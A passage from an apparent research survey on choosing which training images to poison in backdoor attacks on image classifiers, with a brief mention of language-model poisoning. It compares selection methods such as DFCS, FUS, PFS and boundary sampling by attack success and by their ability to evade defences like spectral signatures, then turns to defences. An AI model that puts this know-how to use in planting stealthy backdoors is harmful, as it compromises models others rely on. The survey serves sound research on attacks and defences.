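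The bound gives the method limited support, because it shows that the selected set can imitate the pool's average effect, while an attacker wants an above-average effect. Averaged over many draws, a random set also matches the pool's average. Coverage probably makes the attack more consistent across test inputs. A random set might strongly affect triggered pictures of ships but barely affect those of frogs, whereas a representative set should have some effect on both. The argument also adds up the effects of separate images, so it does not model redundancy in the sense of $b_{ij}$.

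In their full comparison, Yang and colleagues tested seven selection methods, with poison budgets from 20 images on CIFAR-10 to 150 on Tiny ImageNet. The table gives each method's average and lowest ASR across the six combinations of dataset and attack.

| Method | What it favours | Average ASR | Lowest ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | nothing | 83.4% | 68.3% |
| FUS | images the model keeps forgetting | 87.6% | 78.7% |
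| High-frequency energy | images with much fine detail | 87.8% | 84.3% |
| Proxy attack-free strategy | images that the trigger changes little | 88.2% | 83.4% |
| IFS | influential images, equally from each class | 89.1% | 85.4% |
| Representation distance | predictions far from the target | 91.1% | 87.4% |
| DFCS | coverage of the pool | 96.3% | 93.8% |

DFCS led the next best method by 2.4 to 8.7 points, with almost no change in clean accuracy. It took less than a minute on every dataset, while IFS took between 11 minutes and six hours.

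Further tests on CIFAR-10, with 20 poisoned images and a patch trigger, show which parts of the method help. Each row after the first adds one feature of the method or is closer to the full version.

| Choice of 20 images | ASR |
|---|---|
| Random | 81.2% |
| Random, with the class proportions of the DFCS set | 87.4% |
| Random image from each DFCS cluster | 90.9% |
| Central images, clustering each class separately | 96.9% |
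| DFCS | 98.3% |

Choosing the central image of each cluster instead of a random one added 7.4 points. Spreading random choices over the clusters added less than that when the class proportions were the same. Typical images may therefore be good poison in their own right, as they seemed to be in IFS. However, a central image also lowers the coverage error, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of typicality from that of coverage.

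Selecting for variety can also weaken an attack. In another test, Yang and colleagues replaced K-means with k-center, which tries to leave no candidate far from a selected image. The ASR fell to about 51%, well below random selection. K-center uses part of a very small budget to cover isolated candidates that represent almost no others, while K-means minimises the average distance and so favours the crowded parts of the pool.

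The ASR stayed between 95.5% and 98.3% when the attacker compared images using any of five other pretrained networks. It varied more with the victim's architecture and optimiser. It was between 97% and 99% for three convolutional networks but 89.7% for a transformer, and it fell to between 86% and 92% when the victim trained with Adam instead of the default optimiser.

All of these tests used images and false labels. For language models, the closest evidence comes from the diversity penalty, which nearly matched SAILS on one backdoor but fell 20 points short on another. Yang and colleagues did not test SAILS, and Muhamed and colleagues did not test DFCS, so it is unclear how much an attacker would gain by using hundreds of trial runs instead of a few seconds of clustering.

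## When the attacker's stand-in model differs from the victim's

Ranking examples by score also relies on the surrogate model resembling the victim. The poison sets that SAILS chose for one language model lost most of their advantage on other language models, and attackers targeting image models face the same risk.

The cost of a mismatch depends on how well the surrogate's scores track each example's effect on the victim. Suppose that effects add up, and that scores and effects both follow normal distributions with a correlation of $\rho$. If the attacker poisons the highest-scoring fraction $q$ of the pool, the average effect of the chosen examples exceeds the pool's average by

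$$\rho\,\sigma_a\, i(q)$$

where $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of the effects and $i(q)$ is the average score of the chosen fraction, in standard deviations above the mean. It is about 2.7 for the top 1% and 1.8 for the top 10%. A surrogate with a correlation of 0.6 therefore keeps 60% of the gain that perfect scores would bring, and one with a correlation of 0.1 keeps a tenth.

In this simple model, selection does worse than random only if the correlation is negative. Real poison sets can do worse than random before the correlation turns negative, because high-scoring examples are often alike. If the scores don't predict which examples work on the victim, the attacker gains nothing from them but still has a redundant set.

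### What can differ

The victim's model may have a different architecture from the attacker's stand-in. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared many backdoor attacks on image classifiers under common settings. A blended trigger worked about equally well on three architectures, but a small patch worked especially well on one called VGG19-BN. Three attacks that vary the trigger from image to image generally did worse on VGG19-BN than on the others. These tests didn't use a method for selecting which examples to poison, but they suggest that a stand-in with a different architecture may learn the trigger more or less easily than the victim's model does.

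Data augmentation, which randomly crops, flips or otherwise alters images during training, can also differ. In the benchmark, models usually learned poisoned images faster than clean ones, but they sometimes learned images with the patch more slowly than clean ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that the patch was too small to survive augmentation reliably. A surrogate trained without augmentation would always train on the whole patch, so its forgetting counts would come from an easier task than the victim's.

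The counts also depend on the trigger and the poisoning rate. With a blended trigger on CIFAR-10, models forgot a smaller share of the poisoned images as the trigger became stronger or the rate rose. When trigger strength and poisoning rate were both high enough, models forgot poisoned images less often than clean ones. An attacker who runs trials with a strong trigger and then attacks with a faint one may therefore rank images by counts that no longer apply.

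Changing the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates, can weaken an attack even when no surrogate is involved, as it did for DFCS. A drop in ASR on a new victim therefore shows that the selection failed to transfer only if the selected set also no longer outperforms random sets on that victim.

Finally, an attacker who matches every other training setting may still not know the victim's random seed, which determines the starting parameters and the order of the data.

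### Does forgetting-based selection transfer?

Xia and colleagues described the sets chosen by FUS as strongly transferable. The 2023 paper on the proxy attack-free strategy (PFS) disputed this, reporting that selection can be less effective when the attacker's trial settings differ from the victim's.

Later results partly support each side. FUS did badly in the learned-mask experiments, though this may be because the clean originals were missing rather than because the surrogate was smaller. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, FUS still beat random selection when the surrogate was a PreActResNet-18 and the victim was a ResNet-18, a closely related architecture. A small mismatch evidently doesn't cancel FUS's advantage, but this comparison didn't test a large one.

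### Images that the trigger barely changes

PFS avoids trial attacks altogether. It uses a pretrained encoder $E$ and gives each candidate $x$ the score

$$s(x) = \cos\big(E(x),\ E(T(x))\big)$$

which is the cosine similarity between the clean image and its triggered version $T(x)$. The method has three steps.

1. Compute the score of every candidate.
2. Keep a pool of the highest-scoring candidates that is larger than the poison budget.
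3. Draw the poison set at random from that pool.

Suppose a patch slightly changes the features of a crowded street scene (similarity 0.97) but changes those of a plain blue sky more (similarity 0.80). The street scene is more likely to enter the pool. In the developers' experiments, high-similarity images gave a much higher ASR than low-similarity ones.

PFS draws at random from the pool because high similarity alone does not guarantee variety. The pool's size sets the balance between similarity and variety. If the pool is no larger than the budget, PFS just ranks candidates by similarity, and if it includes every candidate, PFS selects at random. The curvature filter in FUS++ needed the same compromise.

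One explanation for the benefit of similarity is that the poisoned image still looks like its original class. The training data contain many clean images of that class with the correct label, so the model has to rely on the small difference the trigger makes to give the poisoned image a different label. If the trigger had changed the features a lot, the model could have learned a response to that particular combination of trigger and image, which might not carry over to other images.

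The explanation assumes that the encoder and the victim respond to the same features. An encoder that barely responds to small patches would give every candidate a score near 1, and the ranking would be mostly noise. PFS therefore replaces the surrogate with another stand-in, but one that doesn't require guessing the victim's training settings.

### Images with fine detail

High-frequency energy screening, which Xun and colleagues proposed in 2024, needs neither a surrogate nor an encoder. An image can be written as a sum of wave patterns. Slow waves describe broad areas of light and colour, and fast ones describe edges and texture. The energy of the fast waves is

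$$E_{\text{high}}(x) = \sum_{(u,v)\in \Omega} \lvert F_x(u,v)\rvert^2$$

where $F_x(u,v)$ is the strength of the wave with horizontal frequency $u$ and vertical frequency $v$, and $\Omega$ is the set of frequencies that count as high. The attacker favours images with high energy.

For a row of four pixels, the strength of the fastest wave is the first value minus the second, plus the third, minus the fourth. Its energy is the square of that strength. A smooth row with brightness 100, 102, 104 and 106 has a strength of −4 and an energy of 16. A striped row with brightness 100, 140, 100 and 140 has a strength of −80 and an energy of 6,400.

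The method treats fine detail as a sign that an image will make good poison. This would rule out blurred images, an advantage over scores that rate blurred images as usefully difficult. But sensor noise and compression errors also add high-frequency energy, and a sharp photograph of grass may outrank a clear photograph of a ship. The victim might also shrink or smooth the images before training, which would remove some of the detail that the score measured. The formula has no direct equivalent for text, because text has no grid of brightness values.

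### How the two methods did

Yang and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten easily distinguished classes. The table gives the mean ± standard deviation of the ASR over five runs.

| Dataset and trigger | Random | PFS | High-frequency energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 81.2% ± 2.3 | 85.7% ± 4.4 | 84.3% ± 3.9 |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 87.3% ± 4.4 | 93.7% ± 0.6 | 88.5% ± 2.4 |
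| Tiny ImageNet, patch | 83.8% ± 2.3 | 83.4% ± 1.7 | 86.8% ± 2.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet, blended | 93.3% ± 0.4 | 93.9% ± 2.0 | 93.9% ± 2.7 |
| Imagenette, patch | 68.3% ± 14.7 | 83.4% ± 5.0 | 84.5% ± 3.8 |
| Imagenette, blended | 86.3% ± 3.9 | 89.5% ± 2.8 | 89.1% ± 2.7 |

Much of both methods' average gain over random selection came from the patch attack on Imagenette, where random selection did unusually badly. Across the other five tests, the gain averaged 2.9 points for PFS and 2.1 for high-frequency energy.

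Representation distance, which relies on a surrogate, had a higher attack success rate than the surrogate-free methods in almost every test, beating high-frequency energy in all six and PFS in five. The surrogate closely matched the victim, which probably helped representation distance.

PFS and DFCS used the same encoder and attacked the same victims, so DFCS's average lead of eight points comes from how it chose images. PFS draws images at random from a filtered pool, which doesn't ensure that they are varied, and the filter may already have removed whole groups of images that the trigger changes more.

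PFS took 12 to 101 seconds to choose a set and high-frequency energy took two to eight seconds, while FUS took between 47 minutes and more than five hours. PFS took at least twice as long as DFCS on each dataset, probably because it has to encode two versions of every image.

### Random selection against three uncertainty scores

The selection test in *BackdoorBench* used scores from a model trained on the clean dataset. For each image, the model gives a probability $p_c$ to every class $c$, and Wu and colleagues compared random selection with three rules:

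- Least confidence poisons the images with the lowest probability for their true class.
- Maximum entropy poisons those with the highest value of $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, meaning that the model spreads its probability widely.
- Minimum margin poisons those with the smallest gap between the two highest probabilities.

The rules can disagree completely. Here are three invented images whose true class is the first of three:

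| Image | Probabilities | True-class probability | Entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.48, 0.47, 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.86 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.85 |

Least confidence selects C, maximum entropy selects B and minimum margin selects A.

Wu and colleagues tested the four strategies on CIFAR-10 and a German traffic sign dataset, at poisoning rates of 1% and 10%. They used four attacks, whose triggers were a patch, a blended picture, a pattern of slow waves and a pattern that differs for each image. At 1%, random selection and minimum margin tended to beat the other two strategies across the attacks, but the ranking was not fixed. At 10%, most strategies did about equally well.

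Least confidence is the same rule as choosing the clean images with the highest loss, which helped clean-label attackers considerably. It performed poorly here, which suggests that this kind of difficulty is useful mainly when the attacker leaves the label unchanged. The learned mask's tendency to select easily recognised images also fits this explanation.

In 2024, Wu and colleagues considered it an open problem to find a strategy more effective and stable than random selection. Their comparison did not include FUS, representation distance or PFS, so their result is not evidence against those methods. Two years later, DFCS was more effective and stable than random selection for small poison budgets on three image datasets.

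### How large a gain has to be

Wu and colleagues also observed that attack results often fluctuate widely when researchers repeat an evaluation, and linked this to the random choice of images. A repeated evaluation usually changes the training seed too. For a random poison set $S$, the variance of the ASR has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \operatorname{Var}_S\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}\mid S]\big) + \mathbb{E}_S\big[\operatorname{Var}(\mathrm{ASR}\mid S)\big]$$

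The first part comes from differences between sets, and the second from training on the same set with different seeds. Researchers can separate the two parts by training several times on each of several sets.

In the patch attack on Imagenette, the standard deviation of the ASR was 14.7 points for random selection but 1.7 for DFCS, whose sets should vary much less between runs. This suggests that the choice of set caused much of the variation. However, the ASR for DFCS was 96.1%, and results this close to 100% have little room to vary.

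Across the six tests and the six methods other than DFCS, the median standard deviation was about 2.7 points. If it is 3 points for both methods in a comparison, the number of runs that each method needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $d$ points, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{15.7 \times 3^2}{d^2}$$

Reliably detecting a two-point difference between methods takes about 35 runs of each. Five runs of each are enough to detect a difference of about 5.3 points, and three runs are enough for about 6.9 points. Many of the gains reported for selection methods are smaller than this.

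If we apply the same reasoning to the table of results and treat the runs as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gain over random selection excludes zero in all six tests for DFCS, in only one for PFS and in none for high-frequency energy. Yang and colleagues used the same seeds for all methods, so a paired analysis might give narrower intervals.

Selecting examples by high-frequency energy beat random selection in all six tests. The gains were small, but if the two methods were equally good, there would be only a 1 in 64 chance of this happening. Selecting by high-frequency energy probably helps, but the size of the benefit in any one test is very uncertain.

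Paired runs also help in judging small differences between versions of a method. DFCS won four of five matched runs against the version that clusters each class separately. If the two versions were equally good, DFCS would still win at least four of five runs 19% of the time, so this is weak evidence for clustering all the classes together. DFCS won all five runs against random selection from the same clusters.

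Xia and colleagues reported only the best of 30 random runs and the best of 3 FUS runs, which favors random selection. If both methods' results followed the same normal distribution, the best random run would be expected to score 1.2 standard deviations higher than the best FUS run. FUS's lead in those tests is therefore harder to dismiss as luck.

Results also vary with the target class, which running more seeds on a single target cannot show. Yang and colleagues used the first class in each dataset as the default target, which is "airplane" in CIFAR-10. When they tried all ten CIFAR-10 classes with the patch trigger, "frog" was much harder. Random selection fell by some 36 points to about 45%, far more than the typical variation between seeds, while representation distance fell to about 70% and DFCS to about 89%.

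### What each criterion requires

Nguyen and colleagues compared clean-label selection strategies by whether the attacker has to train a model, see the full dataset or obtain extra data. The next table compares the main criteria in a similar way. "Target only" means the attacker must know which examples belong to the target class but needs no other labels. The gradients column covers only gradients used in the score, not those used in ordinary training.

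| Criterion | Labels | Trigger | Surrogate training | Gradients | Repeated trial attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting counts (FUS) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, about 10 |
| Representation distance | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, about 10 short ones |
| Learned mask | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No, one continuous run |
| Clean-label loss or forgetting | Yes | No | Yes, on clean data | No | No |
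| Oddness within one class | Target only | No | No, uses a pretrained network | No | No |
| Contrastive similarity | No | No | Encoder only, without labels | No | No |
| Influence (IFS) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, about 10 |
| Learned set scorer (SAILS) | Yes, as responses | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, hundreds |
| PFS | Target only | Yes | No, uses a pretrained network | No | No |
| High-frequency energy | Target only | No | No | No | No |
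| Coverage (DFCS) | Target only | No | No, uses a pretrained network | No | No |

The oddness score is the only one in the table designed for an attacker who holds a single class.

Wei and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both call their attacker "black-box" because it knows nothing about how the victim trains, yet IFS needs far more access and computation than DFCS. For methods that use a pretrained network, the third premise becomes an assumption about that network. It may hold for everyday photographs, which public encoders represent well, and fail for specialised images such as electron micrographs.

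## What stealth means and what it costs

Most criteria for choosing examples aim only at a high ASR, and Muhamed and colleagues, for instance, did not test SAILS against active defences. Researchers who do care about stealth use the word for at least five properties:

- The attack uses few poisoned examples. The measure is the poison budget or the poisoning rate.
- The trigger is faint. Wei and colleagues measure this by the weight the trigger gets when they blend it into an image.
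- The labels match the content, as in clean-label attacks, so a reviewer who checks labels finds nothing wrong.
- The poisoned examples do not stand out in the model's internal features. The usual measure is their distance from clean examples of the target class.
- The backdoor survives a defence. The measure is the ASR after someone has filtered the data or repaired the model.

Some papers also count unchanged clean accuracy as stealth, but nearly every attack in this literature achieves it, so it rarely distinguishes one poison set from another.

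Selection can greatly reduce the number of examples an attack needs. Choosing images by weighted forgetting counts raised the attack success rate of Narcissus from 46.1% to 96.1% with two poisoned images, according to an appendix of *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*.

A poison set can have only some of these properties. In another test from the same paper, the attacker left every label unchanged and chose CIFAR-10 images in which a small patch was hard to see. The ASR was 54% without a defence. Activation clustering, which looks for groups of images with unusual internal features, lowered it only to 51.8%. Anti-backdoor learning, which finds the examples that the model learns fastest and makes the model unlearn them, cut it to 0.2%. The attack also needed 1,500 poisoned images, or 3% of the dataset.

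### Typical images become outliers

In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling*, Pengfei He and colleagues studied how the choice of images affects a model's internal features and a backdoor's resistance to defences. They poisoned randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images, changed their labels and plotted the features that the backdoored model computed. Most of the poisoned images formed a cluster separate from the clean images of the target class. Several defences look for this kind of separation.

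They then measured how far each poisoned image was from the centre of its true class, using a clean model and the image without the trigger. They also measured how far it was from the centre of the target class, using the backdoored model and the image with the trigger. The two distances were negatively correlated, so the images most typical of their own class tended to be farthest from the target class. A clear photograph of a frog still has a frog's features after someone labels it "truck". Random selection mostly picks such images, because most images lie fairly close to the centre of their class.

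A training image that is an outlier in the model's features may still have ordinary pixel values. When Pengfei He and colleagues removed the 12% of training images whose pixel values were most unusual for their class, the success rate of one attack fell only from 93.6% to 90.7%.

### The boundary rule

These observations led Pengfei He and colleagues to choose images near the boundary between their own class and the target. They train a surrogate on clean data and compare two of its probabilities for each image $x$, the one for the true class $y$ and the one for the target $t$. An image qualifies if

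$$\lvert p_y(x) - p_t(x)\rvert \le \tau$$

where the threshold $\tau$ determines how many images the attacker poisons. On CIFAR-10, $\tau = 0.2$ gave about 100 images, or 0.2% of the training set.

Suppose the target is "truck". If the model gives a picture of a car a probability of 0.50 for "car" and 0.42 for "truck", the gap is 0.08 and the picture qualifies. A picture of a frog with 0.97 for "frog" and 0.01 for "truck" has a gap of 0.96, so it does not qualify.

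The rule can also select images it was not meant for. A surrogate that misclassifies a murky frog as a bird might assign 0.92 to "bird", 0.06 to "frog" and 0.02 to "truck". The gap between "frog" and "truck" is only 0.04, although the image is not near the boundary with "truck". Such images may be rare in the training set, but the rule selects only 100 images, so they could still make up a noticeable share of the selection.

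### A model with two discs

Pengfei He and colleagues used a simple geometric model to work out what the attacker gains and loses. Each class is a disc of radius $r$ filled evenly with images, with the target class centred at zero and the source class at $\mu$. The trigger shifts any image by a fixed vector $a$, roughly towards the target class. The attacker takes one image from the source class, adds the trigger to get $\tilde{x}$, and labels it as the target class. The victim then separates the two classes with a straight line, placed as far as possible from both.

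Detectability is the squared Mahalanobis distance of $\tilde{x}$ from the target class, which measures distance relative to how widely the class is spread. An evenly filled disc has a variance of $r^2/4$ in every direction, and with many clean images one poisoned image hardly changes that. The value therefore tends to

$$\frac{\lVert\tilde{x}\rVert^2}{r^2/4} = \frac{4\lVert\tilde{x}\rVert^2}{r^2}$$

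With $r = 1$, a poisoned image at a distance of 1.2 from the target's centre has a value of 5.76, and one at a distance of 2 has a value of 16. The closer image is harder to detect.

The success rate depends on where the line falls. The poisoned image pushes it towards the source class, until it lies halfway between $\tilde{x}$ and the nearest edge of the source disc. At test time the trigger shifts the whole source disc, and the attack succeeds on the part that crosses the line. That part grows with

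$$\lVert a\rVert\cos\varphi - \frac{\lVert\tilde{x}-\mu\rVert}{2} - \frac{r}{2}$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the shift and the direction from $\mu$ to $\tilde{x}$. For a given direction, a poisoned image closer to the source class makes a stronger attack.

In an invented example, $r = 1$, the class centres are 3.2 apart and the trigger moves each image 1.2 straight towards the target. The typical image starts at the centre of the source class, and the other image starts 0.8 closer to the target.

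| Poisoned image | Distance from target's centre | Detectability | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 25% |
| Near the boundary | 1.2 | 5.76 | 31% |
| Typical | 2.0 | 16 | 56% |

The trigger pushes a quarter of the source class across the decision boundary even without poisoning. Poisoning the image near the boundary raises that share by only six percentage points, while poisoning the typical image raises it by 31 but is far easier to detect.

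The poisoned image can be only so close to the source class. If the trigger is too weak to move the image out of its own disc, no straight line can separate the classes. With enough clean data, the victim model then fits the clean images and not the poisoned one, as it would with a stray error. Typical images reach this limit first because they have to move the farthest to leave the disc.

The model explains the direction of the trade-off but not its size. A real attack poisons many images, and a neural network can learn a new internal feature for the trigger, whereas the model's discs are fixed.

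### What boundary sampling gained and lost

The table shows attack success rates (ASRs) on CIFAR-10 with about 100 poisoned images, averaged over five runs. The surrogate and the victim had the same architecture. Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct a trigger from the trained model, and SCAn looks for classes whose images seem to come from two different groups.

| Trigger | Defence | Random | FUS | Boundary |
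|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 93.6% |
| Patch (BadNets) | Spectral signatures | 0.5% | 4.7% | 20.2% |
| Patch (BadNets) | Neural Cleanse | 1.1% | 13.5% | 24.6% |
| Patch (BadNets) | Anti-backdoor learning | 16.8% | 17.3% | 31.3% |
| Blended | None | 89.7% | 93.1% | 86.5% |
| Blended | Spectral signatures | 43.7% | 42.6% | 55.7% |
| Blended | Neural Cleanse | 82.5% | 83.7% | 81.7% |
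| Blended | SCAn | 84.4% | 83.6% | 78.3% |

With the patch, boundary sampling lowered the ASR by about six points without a defence and raised it by about 20 points under spectral signatures. The second change is a large relative improvement, but the defence still stopped the attack four times out of five. The results on ImageNet were similar. The ASR fell from 92.5% to 90.2% without a defence and rose from 6.9% to 19.3% under spectral signatures.

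Boundary sampling did little or nothing for some other attacks. Neural Cleanse barely lowered the blended trigger's ASR, so there was little to recover, and boundary images did slightly worse than random ones. Under SCAn, boundary images did six points worse. Turner and colleagues' label-consistent attack kept an ASR of 87.2% under spectral signatures with random images and 86.9% with boundary images. Boundary sampling also made almost no difference to a patch attack that already used extra images to disguise the backdoor (93.1% with random images, 93.7% with boundary images).

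Boundary sampling can be stealthier than random sampling on some measures and not on others. Pengfei He and colleagues suggest judging stealth by how much a defence lowers the ASR. With the blended trigger, Neural Cleanse lowered it by 7.2 points for random images and 4.8 for boundary images. The boundary set is stealthier by that measure, but its ASR was lower both with and without the defence, so an attacker who expects the defence would still achieve a higher ASR with the random set.

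Selection also works less well when the attacker has only a small pool to choose from, which contains few images near the decision boundary. When the attacker chose 50 images from the whole training set, the patch attack had an ASR of 18.7% against the spectral signatures defense. When the attacker chose 50 from a pool of only 500, the ASR was 8.5%, compared with 0.6% for random selection.

Boundary sampling helped less when the surrogate and victim had different architectures. With a VGG16 victim, it raised the patch attack's ASR under spectral signatures from 1.9% to 11.8%, about half the gain when the architectures matched. The sets of 100 images selected for poisoning using the two surrogate architectures had 67 images in common.

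Poisoning more images recovered some of the lost strength. With 500 boundary images instead of 100, the ASR rose from 93.6% to 98.4% without a defense and from 20.2% to 24.2% under spectral signatures. The attacker gives up some stealth in return, because poisoning fewer examples is itself a kind of stealth.

In a test with 50 images, the strictest threshold for closeness to the boundary lowered the ASR both with and without defences. The loosest thresholds raised the undefended ASR but made the attack easier to defend against. In a separate test, replacing 30% of the boundary images with random ones raised the undefended ASR from 93.6% to 98.5% and lowered the ASR under spectral signatures from 20.2% to 17.5%. That last 30% of boundary images therefore accounted for most of the loss in undefended ASR but only a small part of the gain under the defence.

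Clean accuracy was also higher with boundary images, at 95.1% for the patch attack compared with 92.5% for random selection. Pengfei He and colleagues reason that images near the boundary hardly move it. They may be right, but a 2.6-point gap is surprisingly large for 100 images out of 50,000. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, poisoning 20 random images changed clean accuracy by only about 0.1 points.

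### Typical or atypical examples?

Influence-based fair selection (IFS) keeps only the images closest to the centre of their own class, whereas boundary sampling does the opposite and selects images that the model nearly confuses with the target.

Different aims explain part of this. Wei and colleagues wanted a high ASR, spread evenly over the classes, with a faint trigger and few poisoned images. Pengfei He and colleagues wanted a backdoor that survives defences, and accepted a lower ASR to get it. In the two-disc model these aims require different images, and the measurements mostly fit this. Boundary sampling had a lower ASR than random selection in every undefended test on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues' coverage method, which poisons the most central image of each cluster, had the highest undefended ASR in all their tests.

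*A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* includes a more direct test. Zhixiao Wu and colleagues used forgetting counts, which had worked well with unchanged labels, to choose images for a dirty-label attack on CIFAR-100. With 25 poisoned images and a patch trigger, the ASR was 7.0% for often-forgotten images and 69.3% for random ones. With a blended trigger, the gap was smaller, at 64.1% and 73.0%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the wrong label already pushes the model towards the trigger. An unusual image may give the model other features to associate with that label.

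So an attacker who changes labels and faces no defence probably does better by poisoning typical images. But several findings don't fit a simple trade-off between strength and stealth.

The results for FUS suggest that a higher ASR doesn't always make an attack easier to detect. With the patch trigger, FUS matched random selection without a defence and beat it under all three defences in the table. Li and colleagues also found that FUS and FUS++ resisted pruning, a defence that removes parts of the trained network, better than random selection or PFS did. FUS was designed only for strength, so some images seem to help with both strength and stealth.

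The two-disc model also has difficulty with faint triggers. In the model, a faint trigger cannot carry a typical image out of its class, so images near the edge should make better poison. Yet IFS, which discards all but the most typical images, did best at every trigger strength that Wei and colleagues tested with a poisoning rate of 1%. Perhaps a network learns even a faint trigger as a separate feature, which the disc model doesn't allow for, so the image doesn't have to move far.

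IFS uses an image's distance from its own class, while boundary sampling uses the surrogate's probability for the target. A frog against a strange background may be far from the typical frog and just as far from any truck, so neither method would pick it. FUS or a general measure of uncertainty could select such an image, even though it isn't close to the target.

It would help to compare both methods directly on the same victim with the same trigger, with and without defences. Neither Wei and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues included boundary sampling in their comparisons. Under the disc model, spectral signatures should find typical images easily, but the evidence for that comes from random sets, which tend to be typical but aren't always.

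### Choosing images and triggers together

All these attacks keep the trigger fixed while choosing the images. Zhixiao Wu and colleagues argue that attackers should consider the trigger and the images together, because a trigger that is obvious in one picture may be hard to see in another. Their clean-label method picks hard images using weighted forgetting counts, prefers images in which the trigger is less visible, and moves more of the trigger's strength into blue, because human eyes are less sensitive to it.

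To estimate visibility, they compare each image with its triggered version. For a small patch they use the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the pixels, so a black patch on a dark background scores low. For triggers that cover the whole image they use gradient magnitude similarity deviation (GMSD), a standard measure of image quality. It compares how sharply the brightness changes at each pixel $i$, before the trigger ($m_i$) and after it ($m'_i$):

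$$g_i = \frac{2m_i m'_i + c}{m_i^2 + m_i'^2 + c}$$

where $c$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A value of 1 means no change. GMSD is the standard deviation of $g_i$ over the whole image, and a low value means that the trigger is supposed to be hard to see.

Suppose the trigger raises the sharpness by 2 at one pixel, and we ignore $c$. In a busy background, the sharpness might go from 10 to 12, which gives $g_i = 0.98$. In a plain one, it might go from 1 to 3, which gives $g_i = 0.60$, so the same trigger disturbs the plain background more. With the blended trigger, the example images with busy backgrounds had GMSD values of about 0.03 to 0.08, and those with plain backgrounds had about 0.47 to 0.50.

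GMSD is only a stand-in for human judgement. It measures variation in $g_i$, so a trigger that lowered $g_i$ by the same amount everywhere would get a perfect score of zero, however obvious it was. Zhixiao Wu and colleagues support their choice with example pictures but report no test of whether people notice the triggers.

The next table shows the ASR on CIFAR-10 when they poisoned 1% of the training images.

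| Images | Trigger | Patch | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary | 20.5% | 53.4% |
| Low visibility | Ordinary | 21.3% | 57.9% |
| Hard | Ordinary | 70.0% | 70.7% |
| Hard, low visibility | Ordinary | 67.5% | 75.0% |
| Hard | Recoloured | 86.2% | 84.1% |
| Hard, low visibility | Recoloured | 77.7% | 77.5% |

Choosing images that hide the trigger did not lower the attack success rate compared with random selection. But when the attack already used hard images and the recoloured trigger, adding this criterion lowered the rate by 8.5 points for the patch trigger and 6.6 for the blended trigger, perhaps because images that hide the trigger well took the place of harder ones.

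These gaps are not much larger than the study's unexplained variation, since the ordinary patch with random images reached an ASR of only 12.1% in another test at the same poisoning rate. But the loss also appeared at a poisoning rate of 2.5%, where it was 5.4 points for the patch and 6.8 for the blended trigger, so the direction is probably right. With the ordinary trigger, the visibility criterion caused no consistent loss, since it slightly weakened the patch attack on hard images and strengthened the blended one.

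The patch's pattern involves a similar trade-off. When the images to poison were chosen at random, a black-and-white patch had an ASR of 42.0%, compared with 12.1% for a plain black one. But the black-and-white patch is easier for people to notice, and few images contain a matching area that would hide it.

The best way to weight the forgetting counts seemed to depend on trigger size, which is another reason to choose images and triggers together. Giving less weight to common confusions worked best when the triggers were large blended pictures, and a milder version of this weighting worked best for small ones. The differences were only about three points, too small to be sure of from these tests.

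A stronger attack did not always survive defences better. With 3% of the images poisoned using the blended trigger, the ASR was 57.6% for random images and 97.1% for hard images with the recoloured trigger. After activation clustering, the stronger attack still had an ASR of 93.9%. Anti-backdoor learning reduced it to 1.8%, while the attack with random images still had an ASR of 15.1%. This is probably because anti-backdoor learning targets examples the model learns unusually fast, and the model may learn a stronger trigger faster.

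## Using the same scores to find poison and test defences

Attackers use influence to predict which training examples would strengthen a backdoor, and defenders can run the same calculation on the finished model to look for the examples that did.

Computing an influence score requires a model and some test inputs on which to measure the loss. The attacker has the triggered inputs but must guess what the victim's model will be like. The defender has the actual model and may also have a record of the training run, which MAGIC needs for its near-exact estimates. But the defender doesn't know the trigger, so they can't measure the loss on triggered inputs unless someone has already seen the backdoor activate.

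A defender with no such lead can search for groups of poisoned examples instead. These examples share a trigger and a target, so training on each one helps the model fit the others, while the rest of the data helps little. For an ordinary picture of a truck, thousands of other truck pictures help the model fit it.

### Why poison can look like an ordinary feature

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that nobody can find a backdoor without assuming something about the data or the attack. To show why, they pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet without changing the labels. Models trained on these pictures were more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. The altered pictures are plausible photographs with correct labels, so a detector that flags them should also flag the same pictures if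 cat owners had taken them.

Some triggers exist without any attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes CIFAR-10 models more likely to predict "deer".

Every defence therefore depends on an assumption, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. The spectral signatures defence works only if poisoned examples stand apart in the model's internal features. Some defences look for a small trigger and may miss a larger one, such as a hat. Others assume that poisoned examples don't help the model on clean inputs, but correctly labelled ones can help.

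Khaddaj and colleagues assume instead that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. A feature here is any property that an image either has or lacks. Let $g(k)$ be the average margin by which models favour the given label on images with the feature, when the training set contains exactly $k$ other images with it. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more:

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

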